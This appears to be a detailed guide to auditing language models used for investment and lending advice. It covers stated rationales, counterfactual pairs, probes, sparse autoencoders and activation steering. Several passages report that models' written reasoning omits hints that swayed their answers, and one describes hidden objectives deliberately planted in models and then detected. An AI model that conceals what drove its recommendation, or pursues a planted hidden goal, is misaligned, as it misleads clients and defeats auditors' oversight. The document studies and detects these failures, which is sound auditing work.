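A team at the bank BNY ran this test on a task close to investment advice (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026, *Necessary or Sufficient?*). They invented 100 clients, each described by 18 features such as financial goals, age, investible assets and preferred way of communicating. Models picked the best match for each client from 13 fictional advisers and cited three features as the most influential in the choice. The prompt included instructions to consider whether changing a feature would change the outcome, and whether the feature alone would determine it.

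To score necessity, the researchers replaced each feature with the most different valid value. To score sufficiency, they kept one feature and marked the other 17 as unknown. They sent each edited profile three times. The averages cover eight configurations, four of which are GPT-5.4 at different reasoning settings, so that model accounts for half of each average.

The order in which the models cited the three features agreed only loosely with the measured scores. The average rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.349 for necessity and 0.354 for sufficiency. At least one uncited feature scored higher than the weakest cited one in 57.6% of responses for necessity and 58.1% for sufficiency. The strongest uncited feature had an average necessity of 0.698, nearly as high as the feature cited first (0.731) and well above those cited second (0.583) and third (0.482).

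These omission rates probably make the models look worse than they are. They are based on comparing the highest-scoring of 15 uncited features with the lowest-scoring of three cited ones, and with only three repeats per score, a few of the 15 will score high by luck. The three cited features had an average necessity of 0.584, against 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited ones. The models therefore chose much better than they would have at random, but they often left out something equally important.

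The necessity scores may also partly reflect a general tendency for the model's choice to change after any edit. In a check on two Claude models, changing the first-cited feature to its most different value changed the chosen adviser 57% of the time, and changing it to a neighbouring value did so 41% of the time. Some of those smaller changes may have been good reasons to choose another adviser. Comparison with a matched paraphrase, which changes the wording but not the facts, would show how many of the switches could be due to editing alone.

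Averaged over all the clients, the features that the models cited most often were also the most influential, with a correlation across the 18 features of 0.90 for necessity and 0.81 for sufficiency. A bank could therefore learn from 100 rationales which facts tend to influence its assistant's recommendations. But a client's file is supposed to record why she got her own recommendation, and the bank could still be wrong about that.

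Stated reasons are more useful when models choose features from a fixed list of names. When models described the features in their own words, the text at a given position in their list changed 93% of the time on a repeat of the same prompt, compared with 24% when they chose from fixed names. Much of that difference is paraphrasing, but with fixed names the auditor also knows exactly which fact to edit. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that existing tests based on editing the input don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because both the answer and the explanation can vary between runs. Repeating every prompt addresses that part of the objection.

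A model can also name the right fact and be wrong about its effect. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) asked three small open-weight models whether various facts about a borrower make repayment more or less likely. They compared the answers with each fact's estimated contribution to the models' predictions for 250 real loans. The answers matched the estimates for the loan's credit grade. But Gemma 2 9B answered that a high debt-to-income ratio counts against the borrower, while in its predictions high ratios appeared to count slightly in the borrower's favour. The estimates are rough because the researchers limited the number of model calls to save computing time.

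### Reasons that differ when decisions don't

An assistant can treat two groups alike in its decisions but differently in the reasons it gives. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models two versions of each of 8,373 mortgage applications that American lenders had denied. One version kept the original neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other substituted the figures for a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The models approved or denied each application and chose reasons for any denial from the nine standard codes that lenders report.

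In New York, Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications when they appeared to come from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications when they appeared to come from white ones. Mistral 7B denied the two versions at almost the same rates, so an audit of decisions alone would probably have passed it. Yet among applications it denied in both versions, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. The differences in the number of reasons were usually small (Llama's largest was 2.46 against 2.27), but each extra reason is something the applicant may try to fix before reapplying. Instructions to avoid bias widened the gap in the use of "Other", the code that is hardest to contest.

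The models' reasons also matched the real lenders' reasons poorly, but the lenders had fuller files, which weakens this as evidence against the models. The prompts contained no credit history or employment history, although both were on the list of codes. If a model cited either one, its reason had no basis in the prompt, and a bank can detect that error by comparing the two.

### Does written reasoning disclose what influenced the answer?

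Researchers have mostly studied this question by planting an influence in the prompt and checking whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers moved towards the bias, but their written reasoning didn't mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

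*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes both experiments and extends the second to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The models acknowledged influential hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, so the low early figures don't apply to every model. The rate also varied by type of hint, averaging 53.9% across the models for hints that appealed to somebody's opinion. Of the six types, this is the closest to a client mentioning what her brother-in-law recommends.

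By keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this as the models suppressing the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the final answer is a short summary that leaves most things out. Either way, the final answer is usually what the bank files and the client reads. The percentages are uncertain because three methods of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. Any added sentence might also have changed some answers, in which case the model had no hint to disclose.

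Evidence from realistic decisions is less encouraging. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured a hiring gap but found no mention of race or gender in the stated rationales. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, altered the model's internal representation of race and found no mention of race in its clinical reasoning.

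### When the task needs the reasoning

Many of these tests used hints simple enough for a model to use without writing anything about them. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. METR gave three models mathematics problems too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to decode.

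The models often failed to mention that they had used the easy clues. But in 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't decode without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is more lenient than that of the hint experiments, because a model could pass by working through a clue without identifying it as one.

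Jia and Mu (2026) support the argument with a different experiment in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took problems that Gemma 2 9B had solved correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, where the model was usually right, compared with 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. Changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time in a harder set of arithmetic problems, so the kind of error doesn't explain the increase.

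The written steps affect the answer more when the task is harder for the model, but they may still leave out other things that affected it, and Jia and Mu don't claim that the steps are complete. For example, a model might need to write out how much money a client has left after she sets aside $100,000 for a house, and it might do so accurately. Her first name could still influence which portfolio the model chooses without appearing in the written steps.

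Choosing a portfolio may not require much written reasoning, because a model can go straight from "moderate" to "balanced". A bank can check this by turning the reasoning off. If most recommendations stay the same, METR's result provides little reassurance about the rationales. METR also had a second model read the reasoning and judge whether the solver had used a clue. The second model caught 99.3% of the cases, including nearly all of those with easy clues. But the solver couldn't do the mathematics without the clue, so a missing derivation probably revealed that it had used one, and a portfolio recommendation has no equivalent sign.

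The adviser-matching experiment tests this more directly. When Pawar and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning setting, the share of responses that omitted a feature with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% with no reasoning to 60% at low and 48% at medium, but was still 40% at high. Reasoning helped the model choose which features to cite, but it didn't consistently improve their order.

Asking a model for better explanations doesn't seem to be a substitute for an audit. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) prompted DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary when it classified the sentiment of a text. The model wrote more steps, but their measured necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

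### What rationales are still good for

An imperfect rationale can still help someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave other models a question and an answer, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had them predict the first model's answer for a similar patient. They then measured how much its explanation improved the predictions:

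gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 points available. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%.

Most of this benefit didn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answer. The difference is real but small, so a model's own rationale is only slightly more informative than an outside model's. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. It swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women, which contradicted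 that principle.

Rationales are a good source of hypotheses. If an assistant often cites marital status, the auditor should add that fact to her counterfactual pairs, even if the bank hadn't expected it to matter. She shouldn't drop a fact from the tests just because the rationales never mention it.

Stated reasons can also reveal misread facts. Ross and Lo had two models compare investment rationales written with and without web search. One model flagged a GPT-4o rationale that turned to "safety and low-risk" for a client with an aggressive risk profile. A human reviewer could catch the same contradiction by checking the rationale against the client's file. But the models rated how specific and well tailored the text was, and a high rating wouldn't show that the cited facts had driven the portfolio. GPT-4o's stock allocations depended almost entirely on risk tolerance, whatever else its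 rationales mentioned.

Finally, a client can contest a stated rationale. If it cites a 12-year horizon but she now needs the money in two years, she can correct the mistake. The bank should then run the assistant again and check whether the recommendation changes, since in the worked example it wouldn't. A client may find it even more useful to know what would change the recommendation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models for such a change and counts the explanation as faithful only if the change alters the model's answer. A bank can run the same check before the client acts on the explanation. Otherwise, she might pay off a debt because the explanation named it, when the recommendation depended on her age.

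## Finding the internal features that represent facts and wording

A rationale is more text from the same model, so it can leave out the same things as the recommendation. With an open-weight model, an auditor can also examine the activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Suppose the assistant recommends 60% in stocks for both Karen and Kevin. It passes the name test, but the auditor may still be able to read the client's gender from the activations just before the recommendation. This isn't a fault in itself, since a model needs the client's gender to write "she", but it means the information was available when the model chose the portfolio. With a different prompt or product, gender might affect the recommendation.

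Activations can also help explain a failure. If a shorter horizon doesn't lower the stock allocation, the model may have lost that fact before making the decision, or kept it but given it no weight.

### Recording the activations

1. Take the counterfactual pairs from the behavioural tests, including the matched paraphrases.
2. Run every prompt through the model and save the activations at two positions. The reading position is the last token of the edited words, such as "2 years". The decision position is the last token before the recommendation.
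3. Compare the two versions of each prompt at both positions, and check any finding on clients that played no part in producing it.

At each position and layer, the activations form a list of numbers called a vector, with 3,584 entries in Google's Gemma 2 9B. These models process text from left to right, so the tokens before the edit should have the same activations in both versions. If they don't, the auditor probably changed something else by accident or misaligned the tokens.

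Different words always produce different activations at the reading position, so a difference there means little. Activations at the decision position are more informative, and there are three common ways to analyze them.

### Difference of means

The simplest method subtracts one average vector from another:

d = average activations with "2 years" − average activations with "12 years"

Suppose each vector had only two entries, averaging (3.2, 2.1) for the short horizon and (1.1, 2.0) for the long one. Then d is (2.1, 0.1), so almost all the information about the horizon is in the first entry. To read a new client's horizon, the auditor multiplies the client's activations by d, entry by entry, and adds up the results. A client with activations (2.9, 1.5) scores 2.9 × 2.1 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 6.24. This is higher than 4.72, the score of the point halfway between the two averages, so the method classifies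 the client's horizon as short.

The same subtraction works for wording, with file notes in one group and clients' own sentences in the other. If rewriting the file moves the activations at the decision position further than changing the horizon does, the auditor has a reason to run more wording tests. The larger movement doesn't prove that wording affects the recommendation, because large movements in some directions barely change the output.

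### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations. The usual kind, logistic regression, estimates the probability that the horizon is short as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and w · h is the same multiply-and-add calculation as before. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labelled examples. Unlike a difference of means, a probe can learn to discount entries that vary between clients for unrelated reasons.

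It can also learn nonsense. With 3,584 entries and only 100 prompts, some set of weights will almost always separate the prompts perfectly, even if the auditor assigned the labels by tossing a coin. She therefore has to test the probe on new clients, and should check that a probe trained on shuffled labels does no better than guessing. Here are invented results for 200 new clients, where guessing would score 50%:

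| Fact | Accuracy at the reading position | Accuracy at the decision position | Does the recommendation respond? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk tolerance | 99% | 96% | Yes |
| Time horizon | 99% | 54% | No |
| Gender | 98% | 91% | No |

The horizon seems to disappear between the two positions, while gender reaches the decision without affecting it in these tests.

An auditor can also train the horizon probe on file notes and test it on clients' own sentences. If the probe's accuracy falls sharply, the model may represent the same fact differently depending on the wording, which could help explain a paraphrase flip.

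### Sparse autoencoders

Both of those methods require the auditor to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of candidate concepts without being told what to look for. It is a small separate network that rewrites the activations h as a much longer list z, then tries to rebuild the original from that list:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

rebuilt h = W₂z + b₂

Here f sets most entries to zero. Training chooses the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

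(squared difference between h and rebuilt h) + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

A larger λ makes the network use fewer entries of z at a time. Each entry is a feature, which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. To compare a counterfactual pair, the auditor subtracts one list of feature values from the other and looks at the largest differences.

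### A feature for race in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace combined a sparse autoencoder with a probe. They ran hospital discharge summaries for Black and white patients through two Gemma 2 models, took each autoencoder feature's highest value in each summary, and trained a probe to predict the patient's race from those values. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, so the probe had to rely mostly on other content.

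In each model, the probe gave the most weight to a feature for African-American identity. In the larger model, this feature alone was higher for a randomly chosen Black patient than for a randomly chosen white one about 72% of the time. It activated on "Black" and "African American", and on conditions that are comparatively common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also activated on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police, associations that a test for explicit mentions of race would have missed.

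The features' published labels were often wrong for medical text. One feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" fired on heart-valve replacements, and another labeled as being about highway development fired on words such as "bypass". Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new descriptions from the clinical passages that activated each feature. A bank would need to do the same with client files, where "exposure" and "bond" rarely have their everyday meanings.

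Next, they steered the models by changing a feature while the model ran. They raised the Black-identity feature for 500 hospital cases and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising a white-identity feature changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The prompt made the models state the patient's race before answering, yet none of the reasoning that followed mentioned race.

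Those increases show that strongly steering the feature can change the models' answers, but they don't measure how much race affects the models' ordinary predictions. Ahsan and Wallace had chosen the steering strength on 100 other cases, favouring strengths that produced many "yes" answers without making the text unnatural.

Switching the feature off had a clear effect on a simple task. The models wrote 500 invented patient histories for each of three conditions, and the researchers counted how many of the patients were Black:

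| Condition | No change | Prompt warns against stereotypes | Feature switched off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cocaine abuse (smaller model) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension (smaller model) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (larger model) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

This success didn't carry over to realistic tasks. The researchers made counterfactual pairs by adding "African-American" or "white" to real patient notes, then asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition. They also asked whether patients in a set of written scenarios should get pain medication. All five combinations of model and task showed a significant racial difference. The largest, for fibroids, would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 62%. Switching off every race feature they had found (seven in one model, nine in the other) left the racial gap unaffected in three of the five cases and reduced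 it only slightly in the other two. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four cases, although it over-corrected on the question about cocaine abuse.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in longer, more complex cases, the models spread information about race across many features and mix it with clinical concepts. If so, a bank that finds and disables a "gender" feature may leave most of the information about gender in place.

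### Scanning for economic concepts

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to finance in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, which first circulated in 2025. They used a public sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B that has 131,072 features, most of them unrelated to money. They chose 46 topics, such as risk aversion and monetary policy, rather than naming every feature. For each topic, they had a language model write short example texts and recorded which features the texts activated.

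A feature's score for a topic is its average activation on that topic's texts, multiplied by the share of its above-average activation that falls on the topic. Suppose a feature's averages on three topics are 8, 2 and 2. Its overall average is 4, and only the first topic is above that, so its score for the first topic is 8 × 1 = 8. A feature with averages of 8, 7 and 0 has an overall average of 5, which it exceeds by 3 on the first topic and 2 on the second. Its score for the first topic is 8 × 3/5 = 4.8, which is lower because the feature is less specific. The researchers dropped features that were spread over many topics or scored poorly, which left 7,278.

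They then gave the model the same news article with different questions. One article reported that the bank BNY Mellon had lost a fund client and was cutting jobs. The most prominent features concerned passive investing when the question was about the S&P 500, and human resources when it was about employment. The researchers had subtracted the activity common to all the questions, which makes the contrast look sharper than it would in the raw activations.

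A feature can be active without affecting the answer, so they also estimated each feature's contribution:

contribution = sum over tokens of (activation × sensitivity of the answer to that activation)

The "answer" here is the log-odds of predicting an increase rather than a decrease. If a feature has an activation of 3 at one token, and each extra unit of activation would raise the log-odds by 0.02, that token contributes 0.06. The estimate assumes the effect is proportional to the activation, which is only approximately true. For forecasts of business investment, corporate-finance topics accounted for 61% of the total contribution. An auditor could use the same calculation to see whether features for time horizon or for gender contribute more to a recommendation.

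Chen and colleagues also asked the model to weight the topics it considered relevant, and compared its weights with the scan. The two agreed only partly, and the correlation was not statistically significant for four of the 14 forecasts. In the abstract, they call this "a stark disconnect", which seems too strong when ten of the 14 correlations were significant. The scan is also imperfect, so its errors could explain some of the disagreement.

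Another of their results is relevant to counterfactual pairs. When they instructed the model to be "100% more risk-averse", the features for risk aversion changed most, but features for other topics changed too, in one case by about half as much. Stronger instructions eventually made the model choose a project worth $7 million over an equally risky one worth $12 million. Raising a single risk-aversion feature directly never caused that mistake. Direct steering was bound to look more selective in the scan, because it adds one feature and the scan counts features, so the wrong choice of project is stronger evidence that the instructions had side effects. Changing "moderate" to "conservative" in a client's file may likewise affect more than the model's representation of her risk tolerance, and comparing the features would help show what else changed.

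### Looking for a preference for Bitcoin

In *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, Wu (2026) first tested behaviour by having nine models rank Bitcoin and seven other assets. Bitcoin came fifth on average when the question was about reliable money, and close to first when the question was about what an autonomous AI agent would want. Swapping the listed attributes of Bitcoin and Treasury bills moved Bitcoin by up to two places, while hiding the assets' names never moved it by more than one. The rankings therefore depended more on the stated facts about each asset than on its name, but they also depended heavily on the question.

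To look inside Gemma 3 27B, Wu ran 60 prompts through it, 15 of them about Bitcoin, and ranked 16,384 features by Cohen's d:

d = (average on Bitcoin prompts − average on other prompts) / standard deviation within the groups

One feature scored 2.06 and the next best scored 0.54. With so many features and so few prompts, a high score could be luck, so Wu checked the top feature on 7,777 new passages. It was active in only 76, and all the passages that activated it strongly were about Bitcoin or blockchain.

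Wu then had the model build portfolios for 324 investor profiles. The average Bitcoin allocation was 8.5%. Amplifying the feature raised the allocation to 13.7% and suppressing the feature cut it to 3.9%, a larger effect than any of 50 randomly chosen features had. The random controls were essential because, at the layer Wu used, strong pushes along more than 80% of random directions changed Bitcoin's rank in the earlier task, so almost any feature could have looked important without them.

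The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 also had a feature that responded selectively to Bitcoin, but amplifying it had little more effect than amplifying a typical random feature. Finding a feature for a concept therefore doesn't show that the feature can change decisions. Even for the larger model, Wu cautions that steering doesn't show that the model uses the feature when it isn't being steered.

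### A fact the readouts missed

Liu and Liu read the activations of their main model, Qwen3.5 9B, to find out why a risk disclosure stopped affecting investment judgments as the document grew longer. They used a probe that ranks the words in the model's vocabulary by how readable they are from a given vector, with 1 the most readable. They also used a sparse autoencoder, from which they chose 24 risk-related features before looking at any results.

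Both methods clearly found the risk at the disclosure, whatever the document's length. The most readable risk word had a median rank of about 80 in the short document and 67 in the longest. In the short document, the risk features were about 60 times as active as they were on neutral text, compared with 30 times in the longest.

At the decision position, neither method could distinguish documents that contained the disclosure from those that didn't. This is consistent with the model's behaviour on the long document, where the disclosure no longer affected the recommendation. But the methods also failed on the short document, where the disclosure did affect it. The model computes its answer from the activations at that position, so in the short document the disclosure must have left some trace there by the last layer. That trace may have appeared after the layer the researchers examined, or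 in a form that neither method could detect.

A difference of means did no better. Liu and Liu averaged the change that the disclosure made to activations at the decision position in short documents, then added that average to the activations in long ones. This had no more effect than their controls.

They had more success tracing how the information travels. This model can look back at individual tokens of earlier text, and it also keeps a running summary of fixed size. The researchers processed the short document with and without the disclosure, then swapped the summaries. Replacing the summary with the one from the neutral version removed about 65% of the disclosure's influence, although the model could still look back at the disclosure. The reverse swap produced 44% of the influence in a document that didn't contain the disclosure. Blocking the model from looking back at the disclosure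 removed 44 to 48%. These shares don't add up to 100% because each route feeds the other, and they are rough because the test covered 12 companies.

From the 54% accuracy for the time horizon at the decision position in the invented probe results, an auditor can conclude only that the model had lost the kind of signal her probe can detect, not that it had lost the fact. The behavioural test is still better evidence of whether the horizon matters.

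### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

If the auditor already knows which concept she is looking for, a plain probe (a classifier trained directly on the model's activations) is usually the better tool. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared such probes with classifiers trained on a sparse autoencoder's features. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The autoencoder-based classifiers did no better, even when data were scarce or examples were mislabelled. The researchers concluded that sparse autoencoders had seemed better in earlier work only because the baselines were weak. After this and another large study with negative results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

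*SynthSAEBench* (2026) reproduces the gap between probes and autoencoders on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features because they had created them. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections, simple probes scored 0.974 and the best autoencoder about 0.88. Flaws in the tests on real language models therefore can't fully explain the autoencoders' poor performance.

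*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stays frozen at random values. When classifiers could use five features for each concept, the frozen versions came within 3 to 8% of the trained ones. Detecting gender from a handful of features therefore doesn't prove that training has uncovered the model's own concept of gender, since a partly random network might have done almost as well.

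Retraining the autoencoder can also change its features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points. They ranked features by how much worse the language model predicted text without them. For the small model GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In the affected models, more than 90% of the variation in the activations lies along a single direction, and each run rebuilds that direction from a different set of features.

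The same problem can make an autoencoder look far more accurate than it is. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top features that recurred to between 73 and 99.5%. The Gemma 2 models were largely unaffected, and 87 to 92% of their top features recurred even without the fix. That is mildly reassuring for the race and finance studies, which used Gemma 2, although those percentages come from autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained themselves. They also checked some public autoencoders. In Gemma Scope 2, which Wu used in the Bitcoin audit, the share of variation missed was about 2.1 times as high outside the dominant direction as it was overall. An auditor can train two autoencoders and keep only the features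 that appear in both.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) accepts most of the negative results but argues that they come from the wrong kind of task. Detecting basketball players starts from a concept that somebody has already chosen. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations imperfectly, so a probe that reads them directly has more information and should be expected to do better. But an autoencoder can list concepts nobody had thought to test, such as which themes in a headline attract readers. The hospital study supports this argument. A probe for race would have confirmed that the model could predict race, but the researchers found the link with incarceration only by reading the passages that activated the feature.

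Sparse autoencoders may also fail to find the relevant feature. In a mortgage experiment described in the next section, they found no race feature. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) planted hidden objectives in two open-weight models, including one to promote a fictional dessert brand. They tried an ordinary sparse autoencoder on one of the models, and the planted objective didn't rank first. They then trained a shared set of features on four other models, subtracted everything those features could explain, and fitted a new autoencoder to what was left. The planted objective ranked first in all six tests. This approach suits faults found in only one model. If every model in the comparison group favoured the same kind of client, the shared features could absorb the bias, and the new autoencoder might not find it.

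For the facts in the bank's specification, the auditor can therefore start with a difference of means or a probe, and use an autoencoder to look for facts the specification left out. Wu and Che treat automatic feature names as hypotheses to test, a sensible rule for a bank too. Suppose a feature called "recent immigrants" is more active for some clients than for others with the same finances. The auditor should read the passages that activate it, correct the name if necessary, and write new counterfactual pairs that change only what the feature appears to represent.

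## Changing internal features to test whether they drive the recommendation

A probe can show that the client's gender is readable from the model's internal activations just before the recommendation, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, the auditor has to change this information inside the model while it runs and see whether the advice changes.

### A readable feature may have little effect

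In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". A probe on the model's activations distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

They then broke the probe down into 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features and ranked the features twice. One ranking measured how closely each feature aligned with the probe's weights, and the other measured how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in the feature. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared on both lists, and only 12 of the top 100. Finally, they removed features in groups of 16 and counted how many answers switched:

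| Features removed | Answers that switched | Change in the probe's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Closest to the probe's weights | 6.1% | 16% |
| Chosen at random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features closest to the probe's weights had three times as much effect on the probe as the features in the first row, but only half as much effect on the model. They made up a larger part of the activations (13.9% against 5.7%), so the size of the change can't explain their weaker effect on the model. Removing 54 features from both rankings switched 27% of answers, and the model still always answered "True" or "False".

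The features high in both rankings had an advantage, because the researchers had chosen them partly for their influence on the answer. But the 16 features with the highest sensitivity scores switched only 5.4% of answers, so that ranking alone was no better than the probe's. The gap was narrower on statements not used to choose the features, where features high in both rankings switched 12.2% of answers and those high only in the probe's ranking switched 8.5%.

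Removing the probe's entire direction switched 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found something the model uses. But its most heavily weighted features were a poor guide to what that was. This result comes from one model on one task, but it gives auditors a reason not to assume that a gender probe's top features affect the portfolio.

### Four ways to change a feature

Let h be the activations at one position and layer, and u the direction for a concept, scaled to a length of 1. The product h · u measures how strongly the activations express the concept. Let d be the difference between the two groups' average activations. The auditor can then do any of the following:

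- **Add** some of the difference, which is steering in its usual form: new h = h + αd, where α is the strength.
- **Remove** the concept, also called ablation: new h = h − (h · u)u.
- **Reset** it to a neutral value b, also called affine editing: new h = h − (h · u − b)u.
- **Swap** in the activations that the model computed for the other prompt in a counterfactual pair, also called activation patching.

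Suppose h · u is 7 for Karen's file and 5 for Kevin's, so that the natural difference is 2 and the midpoint is 6.

| Change | Karen's file | Kevin's file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7 | 5 |
| Add the difference once | 9 | 7 |
| Add the difference 40 times | 87 | 85 |
| Remove | 0 | 0 |
| Reset to the midpoint | 6 | 6 |
| Swap | 5 | 7 |

Adding the difference once gives Kevin's file the same value as Karen's, but adding it 40 times gives a value that no client's name would produce. Removing the feature sets its value to zero, which here is also far outside the normal range. Resetting and swapping keep both files within the normal range.

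### Running the test

1. Find the direction using one set of clients, and test it on another.
2. Start with a change no larger than the one that the fact itself makes, and only then increase the strength.
3. Repeat each change with placebo directions of the same length. Some can be random, and others can come from pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as two men's names.
4. Check that the model's output is still coherent.
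5. Record how far the probabilities or the stock allocation move, as well as how many recommendations flip.
6. Apply the same method to a fact that clearly affects the recommendation, such as risk tolerance. If nothing happens, the method is probably too weak or the auditor has picked the wrong layer.

Step 3 guards against the problem in Wu's Bitcoin audit, where strong pushes along most random directions changed the rankings. The placebo directions have to be as long as the real one, because a shorter push would usually have less effect, regardless of what it represented.

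Step 4 matters because strong steering can damage the model. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this as a loss of capability that grows as steering moves activations away from those that training produced. The damage is easy to miss if the software permits only "approve" or "deny", since even a badly disrupted model will return one of them. The auditor should check how much probability the model gave to the permitted answers before the software excluded the rest, and also test the steered model on ordinary tasks.

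Passing these checks doesn't show how the steering worked. Suppose steering the horizon towards "2 years" lowers the 52-year-old's stock allocation from 59% to 41%, just as editing her file did. The model may now be treating her horizon as two years, or the steering may just make it favour cautious portfolios. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) separates these possibilities by looking at what the model computes next. The researchers trained models to write out the successive states of a simple system with known rules, then changed the internal representation of one state without changing the written text. The models applied the next rule to the changed state, which shows that they were using it. The researchers caution that other kinds of steering need not work this way. The bank could run a similar check by varying a second fact, such as the house purchase,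 and seeing whether the steered advice still matches the advice for a client whose file really says "2 years".

### Equal approval rates, different activations

The experiment most relevant to a bank is in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* by Tripathy and Buckmann (2026). They work at the Bank of England, but the paper is a preliminary draft and doesn't represent the Bank's policy.

In one experiment, researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and had Gemma 3 12B approve or deny each application. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). One had a name typical of white Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans.

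The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, of which 12 favoured the white name and 10 the Black name (p = 0.83). The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points. The model's confidence in its decisions was about the same for both groups, so it would pass an ordinary name test.

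The activations were less alike. Tripathy and Buckmann computed the average difference between the two groups' activations at the last token before the decision. The length of this difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Part of that growth occurred because the activations also grew. At both layer 24 and layer 46, the difference was about 1% of the activations' size.

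They then steered the model on 100 of the pairs. The model had approved 32 of the white-name applications. For these, they added the difference to the activations at 5 to 40 times its natural size, pushing them towards the Black-name average. In layers 18 to 24, the strongest push turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushing denied Black-name applications the other way produced few approvals, and the other combinations of group and direction also had little effect.

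Steering in the later layers had little effect, even though the difference vector was longest there. To test whether the late difference was just noise, Tripathy and Buckmann added it at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. They conclude that the model keeps amplifying information that could affect the decision while learning not to use it. But the late vector is longer than layer 24's own, so it changes the activations more at the same strength. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much of the effect came from length alone.

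The placebo test has a similar weakness. Pairs of names from within one racial group produced much smaller differences, and steering with those differences reversed far fewer approvals. This is good evidence that the main difference reflects more than variation between individual names. However, the researchers multiplied the shorter placebo vectors by the same strengths, so the placebo steering was also weaker. Scaling the placebo vectors to the same length as the racial vector would show whether the racial direction has a special effect.

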